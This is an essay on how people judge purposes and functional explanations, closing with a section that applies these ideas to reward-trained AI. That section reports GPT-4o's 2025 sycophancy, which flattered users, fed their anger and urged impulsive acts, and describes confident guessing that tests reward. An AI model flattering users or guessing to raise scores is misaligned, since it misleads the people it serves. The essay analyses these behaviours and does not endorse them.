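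Before they became ill, the patients presumably judged such explanations as other adults do, so their answers are good evidence against a permanent change of rule. They don't show that the patients answered as they did because they had lost causal knowledge. Dementia also affects attention and the ability to hold two answers in mind while comparing them, so the patients, like the hurried undergraduates, may have lost the ability to check an answer as well as the facts needed to check it.

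A functional default is much harder to distinguish from a fixed rule. If people who know nothing of a thing's history assumed that someone made it for a purpose, they would accept functional explanations of almost everything, as if they had a functional default, while applying the same rule as Lombrozo and Carey's students. Kelemen's suggestion that children believe in design is very close to this. Her weaker suggestion, that a purpose is only a stopgap, does conflict with a fixed rule, because a child who uses a stopgap has no view about how the rock came to be pointy.

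People's beliefs about makers could help to separate these accounts. Liquin and Lombrozo's experiment with hurried and unhurried adults confirmed the link between accepting unwarranted explanations and believing in God's design or in Nature as a powerful being, as a fixed rule would predict. Järnefelt, Canfield and Kelemen (2015) also reported an intuitive belief among non-religious adults that nature was purposefully created, which would explain how an atheist could accept unwarranted explanations under time pressure without changing the rule. But the link is only a correlation, and a general liking for purposes might lead a person to accept both the explanations and the statements about God or Nature.

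### Children in China

American children often hear about creation as they grow up, and the Book of Genesis explains the sun and moon by their usefulness in giving light to the earth. Children who accept functional explanations of rocks may simply have learned this way of talking. Schachner and colleagues therefore repeated the work in China. In a poll they cite, 82% of people there said they had no religious belief and 88% said they had never prayed to a supernatural power.

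A study in China tested 48 schoolchildren in Baoding and 16 undergraduates in Beijing with Kelemen's pictures, including the lesson about clouds. First graders chose functional answers as often for rocks and other natural objects as for animals. Older children and adults chose them more often for animals, and the older the children were, the less often they chose them for natural objects. Kelemen had found the same pattern in the United States, but few children in China can have learned to favor functional explanations in church.

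The *level* of acceptance was lower, however. No age group chose functional answers much more than 50% of the time, even for animals, whereas Kelemen's American first graders chose them for natural objects 68% of the time after the same lesson. As a group, the Chinese children rejected functional answers less often than adults did, but they did not prefer them to physical ones. Some children leaned strongly towards functions and others towards physical causes. The variance in the first graders' totals was more than three times what it would have been if they had all had the same level of preference.

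In a second experiment, children began by explaining in their own words why the first bird, monkey, mountain, river, thunderstorm, flood, hat and boat existed. This avoids the worry that children accept purposes only when an adult suggests them. First graders gave functional explanations of mountains and rivers more often than any other group, and the rate fell steadily with age. But first graders gave no usable answer 39% of the time, often because they said they didn't know or repeated the question. For thunderstorms and floods, physical explanations were common at every age.

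When the children then chose between two answers, first graders picked the functional one about as often for animals and natural events as for artifacts. Adults always picked it for artifacts and rarely for anything else.

Schachner and colleagues also argued from their data against a proposal by ojalehto, Waxman and Medin that functional explanations of nature come from a habit of thinking about things in relation to their surroundings. People with this habit might group a bird with the sky rather than with a dog. Earlier research had found the habit to be more common in China, so the proposal predicts that Chinese adults would accept more functional explanations than Western adults, but they did not. The argument depends on that earlier research, because Schachner and colleagues didn't measure how their own participants grouped things.

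The Chinese results show that children don't need a religious upbringing to explain rocks and rivers by their purposes, but culture seems to affect how often they do it. Schachner and colleagues note that British children did it less than American children, and that in Israel secular Jewish children did it less than religious ones. We would expect those differences if people apply one rule to different beliefs about makers, but a default that some cultures encourage more than others would also produce them.

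The Chinese study did not include the question that might have settled this. Kelemen and DiYanni had asked British children whether *someone* made the first mountain, and an English-speaking child can take "someone" to include God. The closest Mandarin word refers only to people, so the researchers left the question out. The Chinese children often mentioned an agent when they explained animals and natural events in their own words, but nobody has shown that those who believed in a maker were the ones who accepted functional explanations.

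### Noses and glasses

Liquin and Lombrozo propose that people who don't know a thing's causal history use *structure-function fit*, which is how well the thing's form suits a proposed function, as a clue to that history. A wing suits flying so well that the match is unlikely to be an accident, so it is reasonable to guess that flying helped to shape the wing. But fit can mislead. A nose supports glasses very well, but people designed glasses to suit noses, and anyone who remembers this should reject the explanation that noses stick out in order to hold up glasses. If people judge by fit, they can care about causal history and still accept many false explanations.

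Liquin and Lombrozo tested the proposal in five studies with 852 people. In some of them, people compared explanations of invented animals' features, such as the large paws of a "yugren". They normally preferred the explanation with more detail about how natural selection worked, but this preference shrank by 1.8 points on a seven-point scale when both explanations also stated a function. Ratings of fit were a better predictor of which explanation people liked than ratings of how much the function mattered for survival. Fit also predicted which unwarranted explanations people accepted in the experiment with hurried and unhurried adults. "Particles collide in order to produce chemical reactions" has the causal order backwards, yet its average rating for fit was almost 6 out of 7.

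Fit predicted acceptance more strongly when people had time to think. Each extra point of fit multiplied the odds of acceptance by about 2 for people who could take as long as they liked, and by about 1.6 for hurried people. These results don't support the idea that people first answer by fit and then correct themselves if they have time to recall the history. Hurried answers may be noisier, or judging fit may take some effort. Liquin and Lombrozo argue that causal knowledge can override fit, as the case of the glasses suggests, but they leave when and how this happens to later research.

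### What should biology teachers correct?

Kampourakis, in the essay on evolution teaching that includes the green and brown beetles, argues against the view of many science educators that functional explanations are a misconception students should give up. Explanations by natural selection are themselves functional, so "Moles have broad front feet for digging" is a good answer from a student who has selection in mind.

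Kampourakis locates the error in what he calls the design stance, an intuitive impression that living things were designed. He distinguishes it from creationism, a conclusion about where the design came from. The impression comes earlier and seems to be common among young children whatever their religion. A student with this impression may think that moles were meant to dig without ever mentioning God. So teachers, too, should ask about the trait's history rather than object to the word "for".

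Liquin and Lombrozo cite a study by Barnes and colleagues (2017), in which students with stronger teleological preferences understood natural selection less well after being taught it. The preference was a tendency to believe that natural phenomena are directed towards goals, which is much closer to the design stance than to an ordinary functional explanation of a mole's feet. The result therefore fits Kampourakis's diagnosis at least as well as the one he rejects.

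How much his advice would achieve depends on why people accept unwarranted explanations. If everyone applies the same rule to different beliefs, teaching students the right history should be enough to stop them from explaining rocks by their purposes. If people have a lasting default, as the results from hurried scientists suggest, students will also need practice in checking explanations that already feel right. His argument implies that they should check by asking how the effect could have produced the feature. A student who understands selection can say that digging gave moles broad feet because ancestors that dug better left more young, but except for rocks from Fred's garden, nobody can say how keeping animals from sitting down made a rock pointy.

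## Can a thing have a purpose that does not explain it?

Moles' feet are for digging, and digging explains why moles have such feet. A thing's purpose usually explains it in this way, but not always. In *Teleology beyond explanation*, Joo, Yousif and Knobe imagine an old dictionary in a university department. Nobody looks up words in it any more. It holds the conference room door open, and everyone in the department thinks it should do only that. If a visitor asks what the dictionary is for, "holding the door" seems a good answer. But holding the door doesn't explain why the book lists words in alphabetical order or why anybody printed it.

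Cummins's sundial is a similar case, but psychologists have more often tied a thing's purpose to its history, as Kelemen and Carey did with the designer's intention. If people decided what a thing is for by that intention alone, they would rarely see a purpose that doesn't explain the thing. Joo and colleagues ran four online experiments to test whether people rely only on the designer's intention.

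### Straws that became wind chimes

In the first experiment, 800 adults each read one short story about an object. In one story, someone makes metal tubes to use as straws. Later, everyone in the town agrees to stop drinking through them and use them only as wind chimes. In the other stories, blankets become towels, ice cube trays become organisers, and washboards become percussion instruments. The researchers picked objects that would suit either purpose, and they reversed the order for half of the readers, so the tubes began as wind chimes and ended as straws.

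Some people then rated an explanation, for example that the tubes are the way they are so that they can make music in the wind. Others rated the simpler statement that the tubes *are for* making music in the wind. Each person saw only one statement, about either the original or the new purpose, and rated it from 0 (completely disagree) to 7 (completely agree).

| Average agreement that | Original purpose | New purpose |
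|---|---|---|
| the purpose explains the object's features | 4.92 | 3.09 |
| the object is for that purpose | 3.88 | 4.36 |

The original purpose had a clear advantage as an explanation. Each average comes from about 200 people, and the 95% interval for the gap runs from about 1.4 to 2.2 points. When people judged what the object was for, the new purpose came out slightly ahead. That lead is much less certain, since its interval runs from just above zero to 0.9, but the difference between the two rows is far too large to be due to chance.

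Joo and colleagues conclude that people understood that "only" the designed purpose could explain the features, but the averages don't quite support "only". The midpoint of the scale is 3.5, so an average of 3.09 for the new purpose is only mild disagreement, even though everyone in the analysis had correctly answered a question about the original design. Some people may have been explaining why the tubes *still* have their shape, since the town might have changed it if the tubes had made poor chimes.

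When people judged what an object was for, their ratings also tended to bunch into two groups, which the averages don't show. One possible reason is that they saw it as a yes-or-no question. Another, which a reviewer suggested, is that "for" has two meanings, one tied to the original intention and the other to current practice. Joo and colleagues compare the second idea with talk of a "true purpose". Somebody who complains that philosophy departments have betrayed the true purpose of philosophy doesn't mean what the departments now do. However, the ratings split in the same way in later experiments that compared other things, such as use and success, which favours the simpler yes-or-no explanation.

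### Where a new purpose comes from

The townspeople in the first experiment used the tubes as wind chimes and agreed that they should. A town could do one without the other, for example by agreeing to turn its wind chimes into straws but leaving them hanging. In the second experiment, 768 people read that everybody or nobody used the objects for the new purpose, and that everybody or nobody agreed that they should. Present use raised participants' agreement that the objects were for the new purpose from 2.96 to 4.18, and collective recognition of that purpose raised it from 3.22 to 3.91. Neither effect depended noticeably on the other.

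But readers may have assumed that a town starts using the tubes as wind chimes because they work well as wind chimes. The third experiment, with another 768 people, therefore varied how well the objects performed. In this experiment, use and recognition together counted as the town's adoption of the new purpose.

| Agreement that the object is for the new purpose | Good at it | Bad at it |
|---|---|---|
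| The town has adopted the purpose | 4.00 | 2.92 |
| The town has not adopted it | 3.83 | 2.07 |

Joo and colleagues stress that success mattered less once the town had adopted the purpose. In the same data, adoption hardly mattered for objects that did the job well, since a difference of 0.17 could easily be chance. People agreed that melodious tubes were for making music about as strongly when nobody used them that way as when the whole town did. This is closer to Cummins's view than to Wright's, because people's judgments depended on what the tubes could do.

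An object can do a job well without looking made for it, like the dictionary used to hold the door open. The fourth experiment, with 800 people, separated success from structure-function fit. In one story, a factory accidentally mixes five chemicals into some charcoal crayons. Later, people setting up a fireworks display need something that burns bright yellow. In some versions, the five chemicals are the ones that usually produce this colour, and in others they are ordinary crayon ingredients. The crayons then either burn yellow or don't.

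Success raised agreement that the crayons were for their new purpose, fireworks, from 1.46 to 3.19. Fit had no significant effect (p = 0.10), although it may have had a small one. Even when the crayons were successful, agreement stayed below the midpoint of the scale, so the average reader still did not agree that they were for fireworks.

Joo and colleagues contrast this result with Liquin and Lombrozo's finding that fit strongly predicts which functional explanations people accept. But participants in the crayon experiment did not judge explanations, so the contrast depends on comparing studies with very different materials.

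Children's questions suggest that fit may matter for purposes too. Asher and Kemler Nelson (2008), in *Was It Designed To Do That?*, found that preschoolers who asked about an unfamiliar object kept asking about its function if the first answer was possible but implausible. A function that fits badly leaves most of the object's parts unexplained, and the children may have wanted to know why the object looked so odd as well as what it was for.

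### What is it *really* for?

Siegel and Callanan (2007), in *Artifacts as conventional objects*, had already found that a community's use of an object can change what people think it is for. According to Joo and colleagues' summary, adults and children as young as five heard about a new kind of object that somebody had made to trap bugs but many people now used to collect raindrops. Both groups tended to say it was for collecting raindrops.

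Defeyter, Hearing and German (2009), in *A developmental dissociation between category and function judgments about novel artifacts*, found the opposite in adults. In one of their stories, Jack makes an object for catching goldfish, but everyone uses it for carrying bottles, and it does both jobs well. Twenty undergraduates judged four such objects and chose the designer's purpose 3.25 times out of 4 on average. Another twenty, who read that only one person used each object in the new way, chose it 3.05 times. Whether one person or everybody had changed the use made no detectable difference. Children aged four and six had no clear preference in either case.

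The adults' verdicts may differ from those in the wind chime experiment because Defeyter and colleagues asked what the object was "really" for and offered two answers, which may have led people to look for a true purpose behind the current one. The difference may also come from the stories, since Joo and colleagues' townspeople had renounced the straws, while nobody in the goldfish story had decided that the object shouldn't catch fish. People may be more likely to think an object keeps its old purpose if that purpose was neglected than if it was rejected. A new study could test this by keeping the question the same and varying only whether the community has rejected the original use.

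An object's history seems to help people identify its function most when something goes wrong. In *The role of conventionality and design in children's function judgments*, Fong, Puebla and Nielsen (2024) describe an experiment by Chaigneau and Puebla (2013) in which adults read about a mountaineering device with two equally plausible uses and an accident during one of them. The adults still picked that use as the device's function when its designer had intended it, but not when it was merely the conventional use. Philosophers want a theory of functions to allow for malfunction, and these adults allowed for it only when the designer had intended the use.

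Fong and colleagues told similar stories to 150 children. When nothing went wrong, children aged four and five favoured the conventional use over an alternative but showed no clear preference for a designed use. Those aged six to eight favoured each of these uses over an alternative. After a malfunction, neither age group had a preference, whichever kind of use had failed. Children given no information about design or convention avoided the use that had failed, so both kinds of information offset some of the effect of the failure.

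Children also seem to learn that purposes can differ between communities. In an experiment from *Brungarians Use it Differently!*, six- and seven-year-olds watched people use familiar objects in strange ways, such as combing their hair with a fork. The children protested more when the person was Canadian than when the person came from Brungaria, an invented country.

People's everyday judgments about what a thing is for therefore don't consistently follow either its history or its current role. Barrett, Laurence and Margolis (2008) add in *Artifacts and Original Intent* that earlier studies of how people classify artifacts by design all took place in Western societies that mass-produce their goods. The original designer may matter less to people who make and adapt their own tools.

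### Purposes in nature

If people can give the dictionary a new purpose without changing what they believe about its history, they may do the same for clouds and mountains. In *Teleological reasoning about nature*, ojalehto, Waxman and Medin argue that many supposed mistakes about nature are cases of this. On Kelemen's view, a person who agrees that clouds are for raining treats clouds as if someone had designed them, but ojalehto and colleagues propose that the person is thinking about how things depend on each other. They call this the "relational-deictic" view. A *deictic* expression depends on a point of view, as "here" and "now" do. A rock is for scratching from the point of view of an animal with an itch, and it can be for something else from another animal's.

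They developed the view to solve two puzzles. Infants can tell animals from artifacts, so it would be odd if schoolchildren confused the two when thinking about purposes. And Indigenous peoples often know far more about local plants and animals than educated Westerners do, so a lack of knowledge about nature poorly explains why adults without Western schooling accept more purposes. The relational view predicts that people will give one natural thing several purposes at once, and that they can do so without believing in a designer. ojalehto and colleagues point out that the Alzheimer's patients who accepted more functional explanations than healthy people were no more likely to say that someone had created those things.

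The view works better for "clouds are for raining", which can describe what clouds do for thirsty animals, than for "clouds exist so that it can rain", which seems to be about where clouds come from. ojalehto and colleagues could reply that people sometimes hear "Why do trees exist?" as a question about how trees fit in with everything else. For those people, the usual physical answer, that trees grow from seeds, barely addresses the question. ojalehto and colleagues suggest offering people a causal answer that also mentions relationships, such as that animals spread the seeds. If people then chose fewer functional answers, it would suggest that they had wanted relationships rather than purposes.

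One of their examples is more causal than they make it sound. They ask whether pines grow in the California mountains because they are homes for birds, and answer that in a sense they do, since birds that live in pines eat harmful insects and spread pine seeds. In that case, the pines' usefulness to birds helps cause pines to grow there. This is a consequence etiology, and the explanation is correct by Wright's two conditions. The itchy animal's rock is different, because scratching doesn't produce rocks. Someone who thinks in terms of relationships may notice real causal loops like this one, which someone who considers each species alone would miss.

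Joo and colleagues similarly conclude from their results that a person who says a mountain is for grazing goats may mean only that people graze goats there and that it suits them well. The distinction also affects how philosophers should read other experiments about purpose. *Folk Teleology Drives Persistence Judgments*, by Rose, Schaffer and Tobia, describes an earlier study by Rose about a rock that provides minerals for micro-organisms. Whether people thought the rock still existed after damage depended on whether it still fed the micro-organisms, and not detectably on whether it had been dented or ground to powder.

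Two of the three philosophers conclude that everyday ideas about objects are full of superstition, and that a theory of which objects exist can ignore them. That would be fair if people thought someone had put the rock there to feed micro-organisms. But Rose's participants may have meant only that the rock feeds micro-organisms. If so, saying that a powdered rock survives may still be strange, but saying that the rock has this purpose is not superstitious.

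### Where this leaves consequence etiology

The wind chime experiment supports Wright's analysis of functional explanations. People were much more willing to explain the tubes by drinking, which had helped bring them about, than by making music, which had not. But Wright meant his conditions to cover functions too, and the experiment shows that they don't match how people think about functions. People readily say that a thing is for something that played no part in its history.

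That experiment gives Wright only limited support, because somebody had always intended the original purpose. The results would look the same if people required a design etiology, so they add nothing to the evidence from the NICE stories that a consequence etiology without a design can be enough. Joo and colleagues proposed, but had not run, an experiment about herons, whose wings evolved for flying but also help them to fish. Nobody intended either use, so intentions could not explain any effect of present use and success on what people thought the wings were for. Asking participants *why* herons have wings could also show whether people favour the use that natural selection favoured, as they favoured the straws' original use.

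The difference between purposes and explanations also leads to a prediction about Lombrozo and Carey's Accident stories, for which few people accepted functional explanations. Sally enlarges the caves by mistake, but they produce echoes that visitors enjoy, so many of the people who rejected the explanation might agree that the large caves are now *for* making echoes. Lombrozo and Carey asked only about explanations, so their results don't test this prediction.

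### "Because", "so that" and "in order to"

Even among explanations, the wording may matter. Lombrozo and Carey's functional answers all began with "because", Joo and colleagues wrote "so that", and some of Liquin and Lombrozo's sentences used "in order to". Kelemen and Rosset mixed wordings within a single test. Their test sentences, as given by Rose and colleagues, included the claims that the sun radiates heat "because" warmth nurtures life and that fungi grow in forests "to" help decomposition. Researchers usually count all of these as functional explanations.

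Boorse's leaking hose suggests that "because" and "in order to" differ in meaning. The leak is still there *because* it releases gas, but nobody would say that it is there *in order to* release gas. "Because" requires only a cause, while "in order to" also requires something like a goal.

Someone could therefore accept one wording and reject the other for the same NICE story. A careful reader of the story about Fred's gophers might reason like this:

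1. Customers prefer pointy claws because the claws damage weed roots, and Fred copies whatever customers prefer.
2. If pointy claws didn't damage roots, Fred would not have given them to all his gophers. So the gophers have pointy claws *because* the claws damage weed roots.
3. Fred, who gave them the claws, had no idea that they damage roots, so he can't have had that goal. So the gophers don't have pointy claws *in order to* damage weed roots.

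This reasoning is consistent. The same reader would accept both wordings for a Design story and neither for an Accident story. If many people reason this way, using "in order to" would have lowered the acceptance rate for NICE stories, which was about half. Such reasoning would also weaken the evidence that people don't need anyone to have intended the effect, because those who accepted the answer may just have been agreeing that the effect was a cause. The same applies to the lemurs, whose large eyes people also explained with "because".

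Another reader might reject both wordings for a different reason. When we explain what someone did, "because" often introduces that person's own reason. "Because larger caves produce audible echoes" can sound like Sally's reason for digging, and in the NICE story she has no such reason. A reader who hears it that way will reject the answer while agreeing that the echo made all the difference. This could account for some of the 21 cases in the second experiment in which people did that with the gophers and the glowing hats. If so, "because" lowered acceptance of the NICE explanations, so we can't tell from the meanings of the words alone which way the wording shifted the results.

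Another problem with "so that" is that it can mean "with the result that", as in "the road flooded, so that nobody could get home". Somebody who reads it this way could agree that Sally's caves are large so that they echo, even in the Accident story. This reading might also partly explain why agreement that the new purpose explained the metal tubes was as high as 3.09. "In order to" can't easily mean this, so it would be a better test of whether people accept an explanation that cites a goal.

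Accepting "in order to" for a NICE story isn't necessarily a mistake. Many people say that lemurs have large eyes in order to see in the dark, without thinking that anybody planned them. Someone who believes that selection can give a feature a goal might say the same about the claws of Fred's gophers, since his customers select for claws that damage roots. None of the experiments discussed here tested the same NICE story with both "in order to" and "because". If people accepted the two wordings equally often for the lemurs, but accepted "in order to" much less often than "because" for the gophers, it would suggest that they accept natural selection as a substitute for a designer but don't accept selection by Fred's customers as one.

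## Which behaviours of a reward-trained AI system exist because of their effects?

Fred gives his gophers whatever features sell, without knowing what the features do. Companies that train AI systems by reward can be in the same position. They score a system's answers, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common even if nobody at the company has noticed what led to the high scores.

### Training by ratings

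A chatbot such as ChatGPT begins as a language model, a program that estimates which word is likely to come next in a text. Its estimates depend on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In *pretraining*, developers run the program on a huge collection of writing and adjust the parameters so that it predicts the writing better. The resulting model can continue almost any text, but it isn't yet a good assistant.

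According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company next trains the model on good responses written by people or by other models. It then uses *reinforcement learning*, in which the model writes responses to a prompt and the company rates them with several reward signals, such as whether the answer is correct and whether users like it. The company adjusts the parameters to make higher-rated responses more likely. Some signals come from people's ratings. People can't read millions of responses, so developers often train a second program, a reward model, to predict what human raters would prefer.

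Suppose a toy system can respond to a user's poem only with flattery or a plain assessment. It flatters with probability p = 1/(1 + e^−θ), the logistic function of a single parameter θ. When θ is 0, p is 0.5, and raising θ raises p. Flattery scores 0.6 and a plain assessment scores 0.4.

A common training rule, the policy gradient, changes θ after each reply. The change is the step size (which sets how fast the system learns) times the score, times a factor for how θ affects the probability of that reply. This factor is 1 − p for flattery and −p for a plain reply. With p = 0.5 and a step size of 1, the possible updates are:

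| Reply | Score | Change in θ | New p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | 0.6 | +0.30 | 0.574 |
| Plain | 0.4 | −0.20 | 0.450 |

Since flattery occurs with probability p and a plain reply with probability 1 − p, the expected change in θ is

step size × p(1 − p)(0.6 − 0.4).

At the start this is 0.05, which moves p from 0.5 to about 0.5125. If every update equals the expected one, p reaches 0.9 after about 66 updates. If both replies got the same score, the expected change would be zero, and if plain replies scored higher, flattery would become rarer. So the system comes to flatter because flattery scores higher, and its flattery meets Wright's two conditions. Such behaviour is *reward-shaped*, meaning it became more likely in training because it scored well.

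Chance can produce a similar result. If flattering and plain replies both scored 0.5, a single flattering reply would still raise p from 0.5 to 0.56, and a run of them could leave the system flattering most of the time. The scores would have reinforced each flattering reply without favouring flattery over plain replies. There would be a loop but no selection *for* flattery, and the outcome would resemble genetic drift. Developers reduce this risk by averaging over many replies and comparing each score with a typical one.

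The factor p(1 − p) also means that reward can only strengthen behaviour that already occurs. Starting from p = 0.01, the toy system needs about 540 expected updates to reach 0.5. Cummins made a similar point about natural selection, which can only act on variants that mutation has already produced. For a chatbot, pretraining provides the initial flattery, since people often flatter each other in writing. Pretraining can explain why flattery was available to reinforce, and reward can explain why it became common.

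It is less clear which effect of flattery we should cite. Flattery pleases a rater, the rater gives it a high score, and the score changes θ. As with the heart, there was selection for every link in this chain. But when a reward model scores the reply, no person has to read it. The reply scores well because *earlier* flattery pleased people and the reward model learned the pattern. Carl's glowing hats had a similar history, because he made them after hats with a different feature, bright colours, had sold well.

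### What developers wanted and what they rewarded

Real behaviours can be sorted into four groups: those developers intended, those they rewarded unintentionally, by-products of rewarded behaviour, and habits copied from training text. A behaviour can belong to more than one group or move between them.

Supportiveness is an example of intended behaviour. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* states that the company designed ChatGPT's default personality to be useful and supportive. If training rewards supportive replies for that reason, their history is much like that of the large eyes of the lemurs that anthropologists bred for hunting in dim light, because in both cases selection produced an effect that somebody wanted.

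The same post reports that attempts to be supportive can have unintended effects. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model that ran ChatGPT at the time, and made it noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing the rollout.

OpenAI traced the problem to several changes that had each looked beneficial. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. User feedback sometimes favours agreeable responses, and OpenAI believed the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. This explanation is plausible, since research reviewed in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) found that human raters prefer responses that agree with them. But OpenAI called it an "early assessment"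 and did not report retraining the model without the new signal, which would have tested the explanation directly.

Flattery probably also helped get the model released. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new version, while some of OpenAI's expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company released it because of the users' response. So even if the thumbs-up signal had contributed nothing to the flattery, this version may have been released partly because it pleased the people who tried it. Neither process required anyone at OpenAI to want a flattering model, and the company's published guidelines for its models explicitly discouraged sycophancy.

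### The goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the company's models had begun to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. OpenAI eventually found that the word was concentrated in replies to users who had selected a "Nerdy" personality, which included instructions to be playful. These replies made up 2.5% of the total but contained 66.7% of the uses of "goblin", or about 80 times as many per reply as the rest.

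Investigators then compared responses from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with others written for the same task. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward signal for the Nerdy personality tended to give higher scores to the responses with these words. OpenAI concluded that it had unknowingly rewarded creature metaphors, which would make them, like GPT-4o's flattery, a behaviour that exists because of its effects.

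Yet the comparison doesn't quite show selection *for* goblins. Responses with goblins may have been more playful in other ways, and that playfulness could have raised their scores. In that case the goblins would be like Sober's green balls, which reach the bottom of the toy because they are small. Researchers could check by changing "a little goblin in the code" to "a little problem in the code", leaving everything else the same, and scoring both versions. If the version without the goblin scored lower, the goblin itself had raised the score.

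Outside the Nerdy personality, the goblins look more clearly like a by-product. OpenAI applied the reward only to Nerdy responses, but mentions of goblins increased by nearly the same proportion in responses without the Nerdy instructions during training. This can happen because a model uses many of the same parameters in every conversation. If θ in the toy system also controlled exclamation marks, rewarding flattery would produce more exclamation marks, even if they had no effect on the score.

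The habit then entered the training text, because OpenAI had reused some model-written responses as examples for later models to imitate. It found many mentions of goblins in the examples for GPT-5.5. That model never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins even more than GPT-5.4 did. Imitating those examples probably explains part of the increase. OpenAI had started training GPT-5.5 before it discovered the cause, so the old reward signal may have contributed too.

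Whether a copied habit exists because of its effects depends on where the copied text came from. If a model picks up goblins from fantasy novels, it mentions them because novelists did, whatever their effect on any score. But the examples used to train GPT-5.5 apparently contained so many goblins because earlier responses with goblins had scored well. Copying would then play the role that inheritance plays in the evolution of eyes, and the goblins would nearly meet Millikan's requirement that a thing with a function be a copy of earlier things that performed that function.

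OpenAI later removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. It also added an instruction to keep the creatures out of GPT-5.5's responses in Codex, its coding tool. The developers intended any resulting lack of goblins, but it comes from the instruction and needs no history of reward.

### Why chatbots guess

Confident falsehoods, or "hallucinations", seem to have two sources. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2025) asked a chatbot for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

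They trace the errors to pretraining. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one person's from everyone else's. Under their assumptions, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, we should expect a pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. This can happen even if every date in the text is correct, because the model copies the way people write about birthdays, which is usually to state a date.

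But a model could also learn to say "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that it often doesn't because most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right is therefore worth 0.1 points on average, compared with zero for abstaining. Of the ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. At a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points, so the 10% guess is worth −8 points on average.

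The arithmetic shows that guessing raises test scores, but a test doesn't change a model's parameters by itself. For guessing to become common in this way, developers must use similar scores as rewards, or keep the training methods and models that score best. Both seem likely, although Kalai and colleagues argue from the grading rules and did not compare models trained under different rules. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) suggests another route: human raters prefer confident, fluent answers, and reward models learn to score such answers highly. Guessing would be reward-shaped either way, but it would exist because it passes tests on the first route and because it impresses readers on the second.

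Better rewards may not eliminate falsehoods. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can avoid them on every input. It also cites evidence that larger models can judge fairly well which of their answers are correct, so some guesses ought to be avoidable. So when a model gets a birthday wrong, the lack of a pattern in birthdays explains why the date is wrong, and the rewards may explain why the model gives a date at all.

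### Three questions about one compliment

Suppose GPT-4o told a user in April 2025 that her weak business plan was brilliant. Someone who asks "Why did it say that?" might want to know why the model tended to flatter, why it produced this particular compliment, or what goal, if any, it was pursuing.

The training history explains the disposition but only partly explains this compliment, which also depended on what the user wrote, on anything ChatGPT had stored about her, and on chance, because chatbots usually choose at random among likely words. When p is 0.9 in the toy system, one reply in ten is still plain, even though it comes from the same training as the flattering ones. The user's pleasure at the compliment explains neither the disposition nor the compliment, because it came after both. At most, it could affect future models if she pressed the thumbs-up button.

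The toy system also shows that a history of reward doesn't establish whether a system has goals. Its flattery has a consequence etiology, but the system is a single number, which doesn't represent raters, scores or anyone's feelings. A large language model may well represent such things, but the fact that flattery scored well isn't enough to show that it does, or that these representations guide its replies.

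### Does training give a behaviour a function?

In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) concludes that a feature which training has made stable has the function of bringing about the effects that made it stable. He calls learning from feedback a form of consequence etiology and compares it with natural selection. The effects of earlier instances determine which traits become common in a population under selection, and which features persist in a system that learns.

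Boorse's leaking hose is a problem for any view of this kind, because the leak also persists through its effects. Butlin follows the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who lists the processes that can create functions instead of seeking one definition that excludes every such case. Shea includes natural selection and learning because both build complex systems that reliably produce certain outcomes, which a leak doesn't do. Human reading supports the inclusion of learning. Boyle and Brown (2024) point out in *Why might animals remember?* that people have brain mechanisms specialised for reading, but writing is too recent for natural selection to have produced them directly. If those mechanisms are for reading, they must have acquired that function through learning.

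Others try to state what selection and learning have in common. Garson's *A generalized selected effects theory of function* (2016) defines a trait's function as the activity that helped its bearer to reproduce more than others in a population, or to be retained when others were not. Retention matters here because a chatbot's dispositions don't reproduce. Garson's *Functions and Populations* (2024) adds that the members of a population must affect each other's chances of persisting or reproducing, and notes that several critics object to the theory's reliance on populations.

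It is hard to say whether a chatbot's training meets this condition. In the toy system, flattery and plain replies do compete, since one can become more likely only if the other becomes less likely. But training repeatedly adjusts one parameter rather than choosing among separate systems, some that flatter and some that reply plainly. Someone who thinks selection needs distinct individuals could therefore accept this account of how the flattery arose and still deny that it has a function. OpenAI's decision to release one version of GPT-4o instead of another looks more like ordinary selection, because the alternatives were separate models.

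If reward does confer functions, some of them conflict with what the developers wanted. Flattery would have the function of pleasing raters and would fail if it annoyed them, but OpenAI's guidelines would count it as a failure if it pleased them. Both standards could be real, since Millikan allows a thing to get a function from its own history of selection or from its maker's purpose. The conflict is a reason to be careful with the phrase "what the system is for", but it doesn't show that flattery lacks a function.

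### Does training give the system a goal?

Something can have a function without having goals, as the heart does. Butlin thinks a system has goals only if it learned to produce outputs because of what they make possible later. He contrasts AlexNet, a program that learned to label pictures from examples with the correct answers, with DQN, which learned to play Atari games from changes in the score. AlexNet's label for one picture doesn't affect which picture comes next, whereas DQN's moves change what happens next in the game, and its learning rule takes this into account. A move that scores no points immediately becomes more likely if it leads to a position from which the program can score. Butlin therefore counts DQN, but not AlexNet, as an agent, meaning a system with goals.

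By this test, the toy flatterer has no goal. It faces a bandit problem, a repeated choice among options with different rewards, where no choice changes the situation that follows. Butlin says systems built for such problems are not generally agents. Pretrained language models don't qualify either, because their predictions during training don't affect which text they are given next.

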